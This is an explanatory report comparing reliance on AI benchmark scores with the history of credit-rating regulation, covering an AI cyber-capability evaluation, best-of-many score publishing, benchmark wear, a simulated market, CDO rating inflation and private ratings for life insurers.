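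The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were at the Critical level.

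Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of succeeding in all 12 runs would be less than one in 20. The evidence about other networks is weaker. Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the attacks, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The test matches the condition about attacking a well-defended target from a general goal much more closely than the condition about finding flaws in many real systems.

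The institute is a research organisation and couldn't have ordered OpenAI to change the rating or delay a launch. OpenAI had also rated both models Critical before the institute published its results. The rating didn't depend on the institute's test, though the test made it more believable.

### Is a private evaluator's score in any law?

A score would have the legal power that credit ratings once had only if a rule required a test and also named the evaluator or the benchmark. The table shows how each of the main rules uses test results and who chooses the test.

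| Rule | Role of test results | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|
| EU classification of models | Evidence, including evidence against the compute presumption | The Commission and the developer |
| EU Code's exception from outside evaluation | Threshold that triggers a duty | The developer, within the Code's criteria |
| Chinese standard for generative AI | Contributes to a licence to sell | The assessor, to a state specification |
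| California and New York laws | Evidence | Mainly the developer |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Possible evidence for a licence to sell | Probably the new regulator |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (not a law) | Evidence for a threshold that triggers duties | OpenAI |

None of these rules gives legal force to a named private evaluator's score. US bank and broker rules did this for credit ratings, so an agency's rating could change how a bank had to treat a bond. An equivalent AI law might require a licence for every model above a certain score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The company could then change which models needed a licence by changing the index's nine benchmarks or their weights.

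Two existing laws could lead to something similar. The European Commission could name a private benchmark in a delegated act. In California, a large developer could write a benchmark score into its safety framework, for example by promising extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. The state could then fine the developer for breaking that promise, even though no legislator had reviewed the test.

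## Why would reliance on a score make it less accurate?

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both hold that a measure gets worse when people act on it, but neither explains how. Economists have worked out several ways this can happen, most of which don't require anyone to lie.

### Effort follows the reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One of its examples is a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. The opponents thought a fixed salary would be better.

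An AI developer can face the same choice. Suppose it has 100 engineers to divide between improving its model's ability to fix bugs, which a popular benchmark tests, and its ability to write code that other people can maintain, which no benchmark tests. The model's skill at each, in points, is ten times the square root of the number of engineers working on it, so each extra engineer adds less than the one before. Users value the two skills equally, and the developer earns $1 million for every point of either, so it earns the most by putting 50 engineers on each.

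Now suppose investors and buyers start to reward the benchmark score. If each tested point brings in an extra $1 million, the developer makes the most money by moving 30 engineers to bug fixing. If each point brings in an extra $2 million, the developer moves another ten.

| Extra reward per tested point | Engineers on tested and untested skills | Benchmark score | Untested skill | Average of the two |
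|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| $1 million | 80 and 20 | 89 | 45 | 67 |
| $2 million | 90 and 10 | 95 | 32 | 63 |

The benchmark score rises from 71 to 95 while the model gets worse for its users. Nobody has cheated, and the model is better at fixing bugs. But a buyer can no longer use the score as a guide to the untested skill, as they could before the reward, when the two were equal.

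The example assumes that the developer can't hire anyone. If the $1 million reward also paid for more engineers, the average could return to 71 with about 111 engineers instead of 100. The damage also depends on whether the two skills compete for effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for a measured task is lower when effort on it displaces valuable unmeasured work, but higher when effort on one task makes the other easier. If training a model to fix bugs also made its code easier to maintain, rewarding the benchmark could help users.

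Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze the case of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. If the builder can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time will lead the builder to put no effort into the details. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed price, as long as the builder will do some good work without a bonus. No one can remove the rewards for AI benchmark scores in the same way, because they come from many investors, buyers and regulators, and none of them can stop the others from rewarding high scores.

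### The best of several attempts

A developer can also raise its score without reassigning any engineers, by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result.

Suppose the variants are equally good and each result includes independent luck that follows a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how large this luck tends to be. With one variant, the expected gain from luck is zero. With two, the results differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the better one gains half of that, about 0.56. The best result's expected gain is 1.54 standard deviations with ten variants and 2.0 with 27, the number Meta tested privately on the Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

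If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a developer that tests 27 variants, each with a true score of 58%, can expect to publish a score of 61%. The first ten variants provide more than three-quarters of that gain. Dave and colleagues approximate the gain as √(2 ln N) standard deviations, where N is the number of variants. This common formula gives 2.57 for 27 variants, which is too high because it is accurate only when N is very large.

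The gain from picking the best-scoring variant is smaller if the variants' chance errors are correlated, as they may be when all the variants answer the same questions. A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. Some of the gain may also be real, because when the variants differ in quality, the one with the best score is more likely to be a better model. If the real differences are as large as the chance errors, about half the expected gain is real.

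Readers could correct for the luck if they knew how many variants the developer had tested and how noisy the benchmark was, but they can't learn either from a single published score.

### Shopping for a rating

Borrowers can do something similar with credit ratings by obtaining several and publishing only the most favourable, which is called rating shopping. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) describes a 2009 model of this by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp. In the model, a borrower can buy ratings from two agencies, one after the other, and decide which to publish. Both agencies are honest and right on average, but the published ratings are too high on average because investors take them at face value and don't allow for the ratings they never see.

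In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, shopping produces more inflation when the agencies disagree more. If their errors are independent, the better of two ratings is too high by the same 0.56 standard deviations as before. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is too high by only 0.18. Agencies are more likely to disagree about complicated securities than simple ones, so the model predicts more inflation for complicated ones.

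Opp and colleagues doubted that shopping mattered much in practice. They cite a study of risky American mortgage securities issued between 2001 and 2007, in which 99.7% had published ratings from at least two of the three big agencies. This is good evidence that borrowers rarely published one rating and hid the others. But a borrower could still have got ratings from all three agencies and published only the two highest. If the agencies' errors were independent, the average of those two ratings would be 0.42 standard deviations too high.

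### When a rule makes the rating valuable

Opp and colleagues also doubted that investors were so trusting. Some of the large financial institutions that bought highly rated mortgage securities also created them, so they had seen the agencies' practices. Opp and colleagues therefore built a model in which ratings can become inflated even though every investor knows they are inflated.

The model has one rating agency and many borrowers, some with good projects and some with projects that will lose money. Investors can't tell them apart. The agency decides how thoroughly to investigate the borrowers and what to publish about them. Borrowers pay its fees because a good rating lets them borrow on better terms. After each round, investors see how many highly rated borrowers defaulted. If the agency has misled them, they stop trusting its ratings, and borrowers stop paying for them. Without regulation,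 the agency earns the most by investigating and publishing what it finds, even though borrowers pay it.

A regulation can then give highly rated bonds an advantage. When Opp and colleagues wrote, banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB+ security as against a AAA one. Such rules give ratings a regulatory licence, which is the value a rating gets from the rule, whether or not the rating is informative. Banks will pay more for a AAA bond that saves them capital, and the agency can collect part of that extra money in fees.

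A simplified version shows what happens as the advantage grows. Suppose there are 100 bonds, 40 good and 60 bad. Each good bond creates $10 million of value and each bad one destroys $8 million. It costs the agency $1 million to find out whether a bond is good, or $2 million if the bond is complex, and the agency collects all the value its ratings create as fees.

If the agency investigates simple bonds and gives AAA only to the good ones, it makes $300 million. If it gives AAA to every bond without investigating, it makes nothing, because the bonds would together lose $80 million and nobody would buy them. The table adds a regulatory saving for each AAA bond.

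| Saving per AAA bond | Profit from honest ratings, simple bonds | Profit from honest ratings, complex bonds | Profit from AAA for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $5 million | $500 million | $400 million | $420 million |
| $7 million | $580 million | $480 million | $620 million |

When the saving is $5 million, the agency still rates simple bonds honestly but gives AAA to every complex bond. When the saving is $7 million, it gives AAA to every bond, which raises the number of top ratings from 40 to 100. It also stops investigating, since nothing it found would affect the rating.

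Even with the $7 million saving, each bad bond loses $1 million overall, so an agency that could identify bad bonds for free would refuse to give them AAA. But it would have to spend $100 million on investigations to avoid $60 million of losses. Complexity matters in the model because the more an investigation costs, the smaller the regulatory advantage needed to make it not worth doing.

Until the advantage is large enough that the agency stops investigating, increasing it can make the agency either more or less careful. In the full model, investigations are sometimes wrong, and more thorough ones are wrong less often. If most borrowers are good, better information produces more top ratings, so a larger advantage encourages the agency to investigate more. If most are bad, better information produces fewer top ratings, so the agency investigates less.

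Once the agency has stopped investigating, the fear of losing investors' trust can't make it start again, because investors already expect its ratings to be uninformative and buy the bonds for the regulatory saving. A regulator could still discipline the agency by threatening to withdraw its accreditation, which would end the saving.

No AI law yet gives this kind of value to a named private evaluator's score, so the model mostly describes what could happen in AI if one did. Even without such a law, rewards for high scores are enough to lead developers to shift effort toward what the benchmark measures and publish results selectively.

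### When reputation keeps a rater honest

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) formally modelled the rating agencies' usual defence that they wouldn't risk their reputations by inflating ratings. They found that it holds only when enough of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

Suppose a rating agency's ordinary business is worth $100 million, and inflating its ratings of complex products would give it a 25% chance of being exposed and losing that business. The expected cost of inflating ratings is $25 million. While the market for complex products is small, inflated ratings might bring in an extra $10 million, so the agency is better off rating honestly. If the market grows until they bring in an extra $40 million, inflating ratings becomes more profitable.

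In Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency that earns much of its income from complex products always has some chance of being too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings if its reputation is good enough. This is the opposite of what the agencies' defence would suggest. A trusted agency can profit from an inflated rating because investors believe it, which they wouldn't if they distrusted the agency.

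In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model agencies that inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, and less when the agencies expect this to do more damage to their reputations. The model predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when investors are more trusting and failures are rarer. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of a reputation varies with the economy, through changes in fees, default rates and competition for skilled analysts.

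In the model of Bolton and colleagues, investors do worse with two agencies than with one if the agencies' own standards stay the same, because borrowers can shop for the better rating. Opp and colleagues object that trusting investors can't explain why the same agencies rated ordinary company bonds conservatively while inflating the ratings of complex securities. Their own model explains the difference by the higher cost of investigating complex securities.

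### How a benchmark wears out

Models of rating agencies leave out something peculiar to AI benchmarks, which is that the things they measure keep improving. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as an instrument that wears out. Their basic equation is:

score = true quality + bias + (random error ÷ B)

The bias covers predictable distortions such as contamination. B is the benchmark's power to tell the best models apart, which Esposito and Zhang call its validity, and is the sum of the individual questions' contributions. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, since questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong can't separate them. A question contributes less if developers have seen it or trained for questions like it.

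Suppose 40 of a benchmark's questions are at the right difficulty to distinguish between models, and the rest contribute nothing. As models improve, only 20 stay hard enough. Developers then learn to train for this type of question, which makes each remaining question half as informative. The benchmark is now a quarter as sensitive to differences in capability, so a random error that used to shift the capability estimate by one point now shifts it by four.

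Reliance on the score causes only part of that loss. The first halving would have happened even if nobody had acted on the results, because the models got better. Reliance contributes to the second halving by making it more profitable to train for the test. A benchmark that stops separating the best models within a year of its release may therefore just have become too easy for them, so its decline alone is poor evidence for Goodhart's law.

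Reliance also gives developers a reason to influence what a benchmark contains. A developer whose models are good at mathematics and bad at law gains when the benchmark has more mathematics questions, and gains more when buyers or regulators attach more money to the score. The ranking would favour that developer even if every model's answers were graded accurately.

Replacing worn-out questions is expensive, and Esposito and Zhang expect private companies to spend too little on it. For example, if better questions would cost $4 million and bring the public $10 million in benefits, they are worth writing, but a company that can collect only 30% of those benefits would lose $1 million by writing them.

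Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write one. Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. Experts earned more for this work than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that the most skilled evaluators are scarce, but the data come from a company that sells their labour, and they don't show how the cost of writing a benchmark question changes as models improve.

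### A simulated market

Dave and colleagues built a simulation to see how private test sets might affect a whole market. It included six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator over 40 simulated months, while the consumers and the media outlet followed fixed rules. A second version used fixed rules for everyone.

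Each simulated AI model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these plus some noise. Developers can't see the exact weights, so they estimate them from their results and decide what to improve. Consumers partly rely on the scores to choose a developer, but their satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities and their own needs. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark matched best. A large positive gap means the score overstates those consumers' satisfaction.

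When all 13 benchmarks switched from public to private test sets, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on those three in all ten runs with language models. In the version with fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks.

The gaps could widen because the simulated private tests weight abilities slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. A public medical test that counts knowledge for 65% and reasoning for 35% gives it 67. A private version that counts them equally gives it 70, although the model is no better at medicine. The simulated developers had put more effort into reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so a private medical test that gave reasoning more weight raised their models' scores. When Dave and colleagues kept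 the weights the same and changed only the secrecy, the consistent pattern disappeared.

The mixed result is therefore weaker evidence against private test sets than it may seem. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any from developers changing what they worked on. The simulation also does not separate memorised answers from other differences between public and private tests. It shows that a private test can mislead if its questions measure something different, but it is a poor test of whether secrecy discourages developers from gaming a benchmark.

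Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market. They chose the benchmark weights themselves and defined satisfaction with a formula. If they counted only consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks would switch from shrinking to widening or the reverse. The simulated market has no new companies and no buyers who run their own tests. Dave and colleagues also did not check whether any real private test set has the mismatch that caused the widening.

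They also tried letting the evaluator sell extra test attempts and early information about new benchmarks. Each developer could publish its best result from up to ten attempts. The average gap widened slightly in both of the runs with language models, as one would expect when developers can pick their best result, but two runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The two versions of the simulation gave different results on whether selling attempts would concentrate the market.

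### Five predictions

These models lead to five predictions that evidence from finance, other high-stakes scores and AI can test.

1. Scores will bunch just above a cut-off that brings a reward, with unusually few results just below it. If crossing the line brings a cost instead, the bunching should be just below it.

2. Inflation will be worse for complex objects. Both Skreta and Veldkamp's model and that of Opp and colleagues predict this, so finding it wouldn't show which of them is right. A better test would be a change in regulation that left the complexity of the securities the same, since only Opp and colleagues' model requires a rule that rewards the rating.

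3. People will publish the best of several attempts. The published results should then fall, on average, when an independent evaluator tests the same models again, and they should fall furthest for the developers that made the most attempts.

4. Inflation will follow fees. Ratings should be more generous when the party being rated pays, and most generous when its type of business provides a large share of the rater's income. If reputation is as powerful as the agencies have argued, the source of the money should make little difference.

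5. Rank order will outlast score levels. If three models with true scores of 50%, 60% and 70% all gain eight points from training for the test, every score is wrong but the order is still right. The order is less secure when the models are close together or one developer games the test much more than the others. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer that publishes the best of 27 attempts can expect to overtake a rival that is two points better and tested its model once.

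## What happened to credit ratings once rules depended on them?

John Moody published the first letter grades for bonds in April 1909, in a book about American railroads. At the time, no law, investment mandate or bond contract mentioned the grades, so they could affect the market only through what investors learned, or thought they learned, from them. Rules that rewarded high ratings arrived in the 1930s and multiplied from the 1970s. In Opp and colleagues' model, such rules can make ratings uninformative once the reward is large enough.

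### Moody's grades before regulation

*The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) studied how the market reacted to the book by comparing bonds that had received the same grade. Some had been trading at prices that implied a better grade, and their yields rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to the rest. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. For a typical bond of the time, this was a change from about 4.8% to about 5%.

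Moody had worked mostly from public information, and Bernstein and colleagues could largely reproduce his grades from companies' published accounts. Investors could have done the same, and Moody had been selling them manuals of such data. The letter grades seem to have helped because they were easy to use. Within a few months, the financial press was printing tables that compared the yields of bonds with the same grade, and recommending trades based on the differences. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds Moody had graded, which suggests that less-informed investors were now at a smaller disadvantage.

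This is good evidence that investors used the grades, but weaker evidence that the grades were right, since mistaken grades could also have moved prices. Still, Moody had little reason to inflate the grades, because the railroads paid nothing for them and the people who bought the book wanted to avoid losses.

### Rules that rewarded a rating

Moreau (2007), in *Regulatory versus Informational Value of Bond Ratings*, traces how American regulators came to rely on private credit ratings. In 1931, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let those banks value bonds rated BBB or better at the price they had paid. For lower-rated bonds, they had to write off part of any loss. Suppose a bank had paid $1,000 for a bond that was now worth $700. The bank could still record the bond at $1,000 if it was rated BBB, but had to record some of the $300 loss if it was rated BB.

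In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A footnote referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of these terms. Bankers were confused and some were hostile, so in May the Comptroller explained that a rating was neither the only criterion nor a necessary one. The explanation had little effect on the market. A 1938 book on bond ratings described it as common knowledge among dealers that they could almost never sell a bank anything rated below BBB.

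The Comptroller deleted the footnote in July 1938, but federal and state banking authorities agreed the same year to give the top four rating categories favourable treatment. By then, the footnote had worked much like a ban, although officially it was not one. Developers could likewise come to treat a particular benchmark score as a threshold under the EU AI Act, even if the Commission never set one.

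In 1951 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates insurance rules across the American states, defined investment grade as a rating of BBB or better. The largest expansion in regulators' use of ratings began in the 1970s. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted brokers to hold enough capital to survive a fall in the value of their investments. Its 1975 rule made brokers subtract a percentage of each bond's value, called a haircut, when they calculated their capital. The size of the haircut depended on the bond's rating. If it were 5% for a highly rated bond and 15% for a lower-rated one, a $10 million holding of the first would count as $9.5 million and the same holding of the second as $8.5 million.

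A broker could have asked any friendly firm for a high rating, so the SEC created a special status, "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", for agencies whose ratings would count. Other US rules on securities, banks, insurers and pension funds later relied on ratings too. Japan began using ratings in its financial rules in the early 1980s, and the European Union followed in the 1990s.

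If these rules gave ratings extra value, bond yields should have followed ratings more closely after each step. The economist Richard West tested this in 1973. After allowing for borrowers' finances, he found little connection between ratings and yields in 1927, 1932 and 1937, but a clear one at the investment-grade line in 1949 and 1953. Moreau reanalysed the same data, this time analysing all the variables together, and added bonds from 1971, 1973 and 1975. In both periods, ratings explained more of the differences in yields once the rules were in place.

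Moreau's result fits the idea that regulation made ratings more valuable, but other things changed at the same time. The SEC wrote its rule after a series of credit crises, which may have made investors pay more attention to default risk. The agencies were also switching to issuer fees in those years. And ratings and yields would also be more closely connected if the ratings had simply improved.

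The idea of the regulatory licence comes from the law professor Frank Partnoy, who argued in 1999 that rating agencies had gone from publishing opinions about borrowers to selling access to favourable regulatory treatment.

### AAA beyond the agency's own model

Scholars and regulators generally agree that the agencies' failures were central to the financial crisis that began in 2007, as Partnoy wrote in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017). The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Like a mortgage pool, a CDO is a pool of debts that a bank divides into tranches, but the debts are often tranches of other securities. A bank could buy the riskier tranches of many mortgage pools, combine them, and sell most of the result as AAA.

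The economist Lawrence White's *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) reports that, of the CDO tranches issued between 2005 and 2007 that Standard & Poor's had originally rated AAA, it had downgraded 90% by June 2009, and 80% were below investment grade. For simpler mortgage securities that had started at AAA, the figures were 63% and 52%.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined where in the rating process the trouble began. The study used data on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, including the results of one big agency's own computer model, which estimated how large a share of each CDO could safely be AAA. The model's results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built, but only 0.49 with the ratings the agency actually gave.

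The difference came from adjustments the agency made after running the model. In 84% of cases the adjustment increased the AAA share, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points. The increases were largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, the average AAA share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% after adjustment. For a $1 billion CDO, that would be an extra $268 million of AAA bonds. In the highest fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment.

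An agency may have good reasons to overrule its model, such as an experienced manager running the CDO or an insurer's promise to cover some of the losses. Griffin and Tang found that such reasons didn't explain the adjustments. The agency also later downgraded the CDOs with large adjustments more than the others, which suggests that analysts weren't adding useful knowledge.

The agency also applied its AAA standard leniently. It had published the probability of default it would accept for each grade, but only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the AAA standard. Most of the rest met the AA standard. From around the start of that month, most new CDOs complied exactly. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its published standards, the tranches sold as AAA would have been rated BBB on average. They put the difference in value at about $86 billion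 for the 916 CDOs.

Banks had a lot of influence over this process. They could use the agency's rating software for free, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. AI developers can similarly run a public benchmark before a launch. A CDO's sale documents typically made the sale conditional on a certain rating. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

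### Shopping or catering?

Issuers' threats to take their business to another agency could inflate ratings in two ways. In rating shopping, agencies keep to their own standards and the issuer picks the most favorable rating. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standard to match a more lenient competitor. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) examines which of these happened.

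One study began with 2,790 CDOs. Of the AAA-rated CDO debt with a rating from Moody's or Standard & Poor's, 84.7% had one from both, and the two nearly always agreed. This suggests that shopping was not the main problem, since banks that shopped for ratings should often have left out the less favourable one. AAA tranches with both ratings were also more likely to default than those with only one, although a tranche that had satisfied both agencies should have been safer.

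For 724 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues could see the assumptions behind each agency's rating. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by an average of 30%, and their estimates of how strongly the defaults were correlated differed by 58%. In the same model, these assumptions would have produced AAA tranches that differed in size by 8.9%, but the AAA tranches the agencies approved were typically identical in size.

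The two agencies reached the same answer because the stricter one moved towards the more lenient one. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than those of Standard & Poor's, Standard & Poor's allowed about 4% more than its own model did. Moody's also made adjustments when Standard & Poor's assumptions were more favourable. After the crisis began, the agency that had initially been more pessimistic about a CDO downgraded it more than the other did. So the agencies' original disagreements contained useful information, which investors couldn't see in two matching AAA ratings.

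Some evidence also points to shopping. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found in 2009 that tranches of asset-backed securities with only one rating were downgraded more often than those with several. But they cautioned that shopping might not have caused the collapse, because most tranches in their sample had two or three ratings. Their data also ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues' evidence is stronger for CDOs, since it covers more of the crisis and includes the agencies' assumptions. Shopping and catering aren't fully separate, because an agency has little reason to match a competitor unless customers can leave.

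### Bad incentives or bad models?

The agencies' explanation was simpler: they had been wrong about the housing market, along with almost everyone else. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. SEC investigators had reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails, and by Griffin and Tang's account, the evidence of misconduct consisted of a few embarrassing messages.

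An honest mistake about correlation could have done enormous damage. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 40 of them default. If defaults are independent, the tranche has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a loss. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national fall in house prices, which would make half of the mortgages default, and that only 5.6% default otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the tranche now has nearly a one-in-ten chance of a loss. An agency that put the chance of a national fall at one in 1,000 could give the tranche a high rating in good faith.

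CDOs made of mortgage securities were even more sensitive to such mistakes because the slices they contained were already designed to fail together in a housing crash. Other economists cited by Griffin and Tang found that mortgage lending standards had fallen, that some borrowers and lenders had committed fraud, and that the quality of risky mortgages had been declining for six years before the crisis.

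Griffin and Tang doubt that a rare catastrophe could explain everything. They cite an estimate, based on market prices from 2003 to 2005, that losses of 35% on a set of corporate debts would happen about once in 763 years. This argument is weak because investors set those prices before the crisis and may have underestimated the risk as badly as the agencies did, which would make the estimate wrong too.

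*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) examines whether the agencies could have met the AAA standard for such products even with perfect incentives. An agency can separate safe securities from risky ones only if they look different when it rates them. If their signals largely overlap, that limits how accurate any agency can be, however honest it is.

Griffin and Tang compared the agency's ratings with the output of its own model, so a flawed model can't explain the adjustments they found or the use of an AA standard for AAA tranches. But the adjustments and the lenient standard can't explain the whole collapse either. Without them, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, which is still investment grade, while most of the AAA tranches in White's figures ended up as junk. The two samples don't match exactly, but the difference suggests that the model was also much too optimistic.

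Incentives may have influenced the model's optimistic assumptions as well as the adjustments, but we can't tell from the evidence how much. The agencies chose the assumptions, and more favourable ones brought in more business. In another study, Griffin and Tang found that the staff who rated new CDOs used more favourable assumptions than the staff at the same agency who monitored them later. Each agency could also have learned from its competitor's very different figures that nobody knew the correlations well.

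According to *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, AAA ratings continued to work for corporate bonds during the crisis but failed for structured products. The same agencies rated both, issuers paid for both, and regulators rewarded high ratings on both, so rewarding high ratings does not always make them unreliable.

Outsiders can check corporate ratings more easily than CDO ratings. Share analysts follow large companies, and traders in credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, bet on whether companies will repay. Few outside analysts followed CDOs. Griffin and colleagues cite a study which found that when a company lost one of its share analysts, its credit rating rose by half a notch, even though losing an analyst doesn't make a company safer.

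Pressure affected corporate ratings too. A 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher and less accurate corporate ratings as competition from Fitch increased. Another study found signs that issuers shopped for ratings near the line between investment grade and junk, where one notch matters most. But these problems were small compared with the collapse of the CDO ratings.

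None of the CDO studies shows that regulation caused the inflation. Banks would have wanted AAA ratings for their customers even without capital rules, and the inflation may have come from the complexity of CDOs rather than their favourable treatment by regulators. A change in the capital rules for US life insurers has since made a better test possible.

### Private ratings for life insurers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but states regulate insurance, and their regulators kept using ratings. A life insurer must hold capital against each bond in case the bond loses money. For most bonds, the amount depends on a rating from one of eight approved agencies. Regulators, not the insurer, decide how much capital each rating requires.

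Before 2021, capital charges had six levels, and every bond from AAA to A minus had the same charge. Insurers could therefore earn more by buying the riskiest bonds at each level. To discourage this, the NAIC replaced the six levels with 20. The table gives the basic capital requirement for $100 million of bonds at four ratings.

| Rating | Capital before the reform | Capital after the reform |
|---|---|---|
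| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A minus | $390,000 | $1.02 million |
| BB plus | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB minus | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

The new charges follow risk more closely, as long as the ratings are accurate. But they also give insurers more reasons to want a better rating. The old system had five points on the rating scale where one extra notch reduced the capital an insurer had to hold, and the new one has 19.

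Insurers could get a better rating by buying safer bonds, or by finding an agency that would rate the same bonds more generously. Many turned to private letter ratings, which an agency gives only to the party paying for them and a limited group of others. These ratings count toward capital requirements just as public ones do. An insurer that pays for a private rating is an investor, but it profits from a high rating much as an issuer does.

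Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, calculated how much each insurer's capital charge would rise if the reform's new rules applied to its old bonds. Insurers with larger calculated increases bought more privately rated bonds after the reform, especially if they were short of capital. Such bonds had made up 1.57% of the average insurer's portfolio before the reform. An insurer whose exposure to the reform was one standard deviation higher raised that share by a further 0.77 percentage points.

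Among bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter, the privately rated ones had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated ones, after allowing for differences in the bonds' terms. When a bond switched from a public to a private rating, its charge also fell. Yet privately rated bonds paid about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, roughly the usual gap between BBB and BB. Investors apparently wanted extra compensation for a risk that the rating didn't show.

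Exposed insurers were attracted by the private ratings themselves, rather than by the higher yields on bonds that are hard to sell. Gschossmann and colleagues tested this by looking separately at private placements, which companies sell directly to a few investors. Exposed insurers bought more bonds with private ratings, whether or not the bonds were private placements, but they didn't make the same move into private placements with public ratings.

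The reform appeared to make the exposed insurers' portfolios safer, but Gschossmann and colleagues found that inflated ratings accounted for about half of the improvement. This is much better evidence for a regulatory licence than the CDO studies provide, because insurers responded to a change in what a rating was worth to them.

### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

The dispute over private ratings became public in June 2026, when Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School posted *Rating Without Market Discipline*. Life insurers' privately rated assets had grown from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or about 12% of their bond portfolios. The study found that these assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk,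 study finds*. Loss rates were still below 1%, though in fairly good years for borrowers.

Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimated that private ratings were inflated by two to three notches, so a private BBB would be about as risky as a public BB plus or BB. They also estimated that accurate ratings would force insurers to hold another $4.5 billion of capital. The agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often than publicly rated ones, despite the higher losses. The magazine Institutional Investor reports that when bonds switched from an assessment by the NAIC's own staff to a private rating, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades.

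The NAIC had seen a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. In a 2024 review of 109 securities that its staff had already rated, the later private ratings were on average three notches higher than the staff's. The NAIC withdrew the review in 2025 after the industry objected.

Egan-Jones, Morningstar DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) provide most of the private ratings that life insurers use. Morningstar called the Columbia study's conclusions "severely flawed". KBRA published a detailed reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). KBRA has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are reasonable.

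Its main objection is to the use of impairments, which insurers record when they no longer expect to get all their money back, even if the bond hasn't defaulted. The study also counted a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of several million. The two-notch estimate was inferred from these impairments, and the data didn't identify which agency had rated which bond, so one lenient agency could have caused much of the problem.

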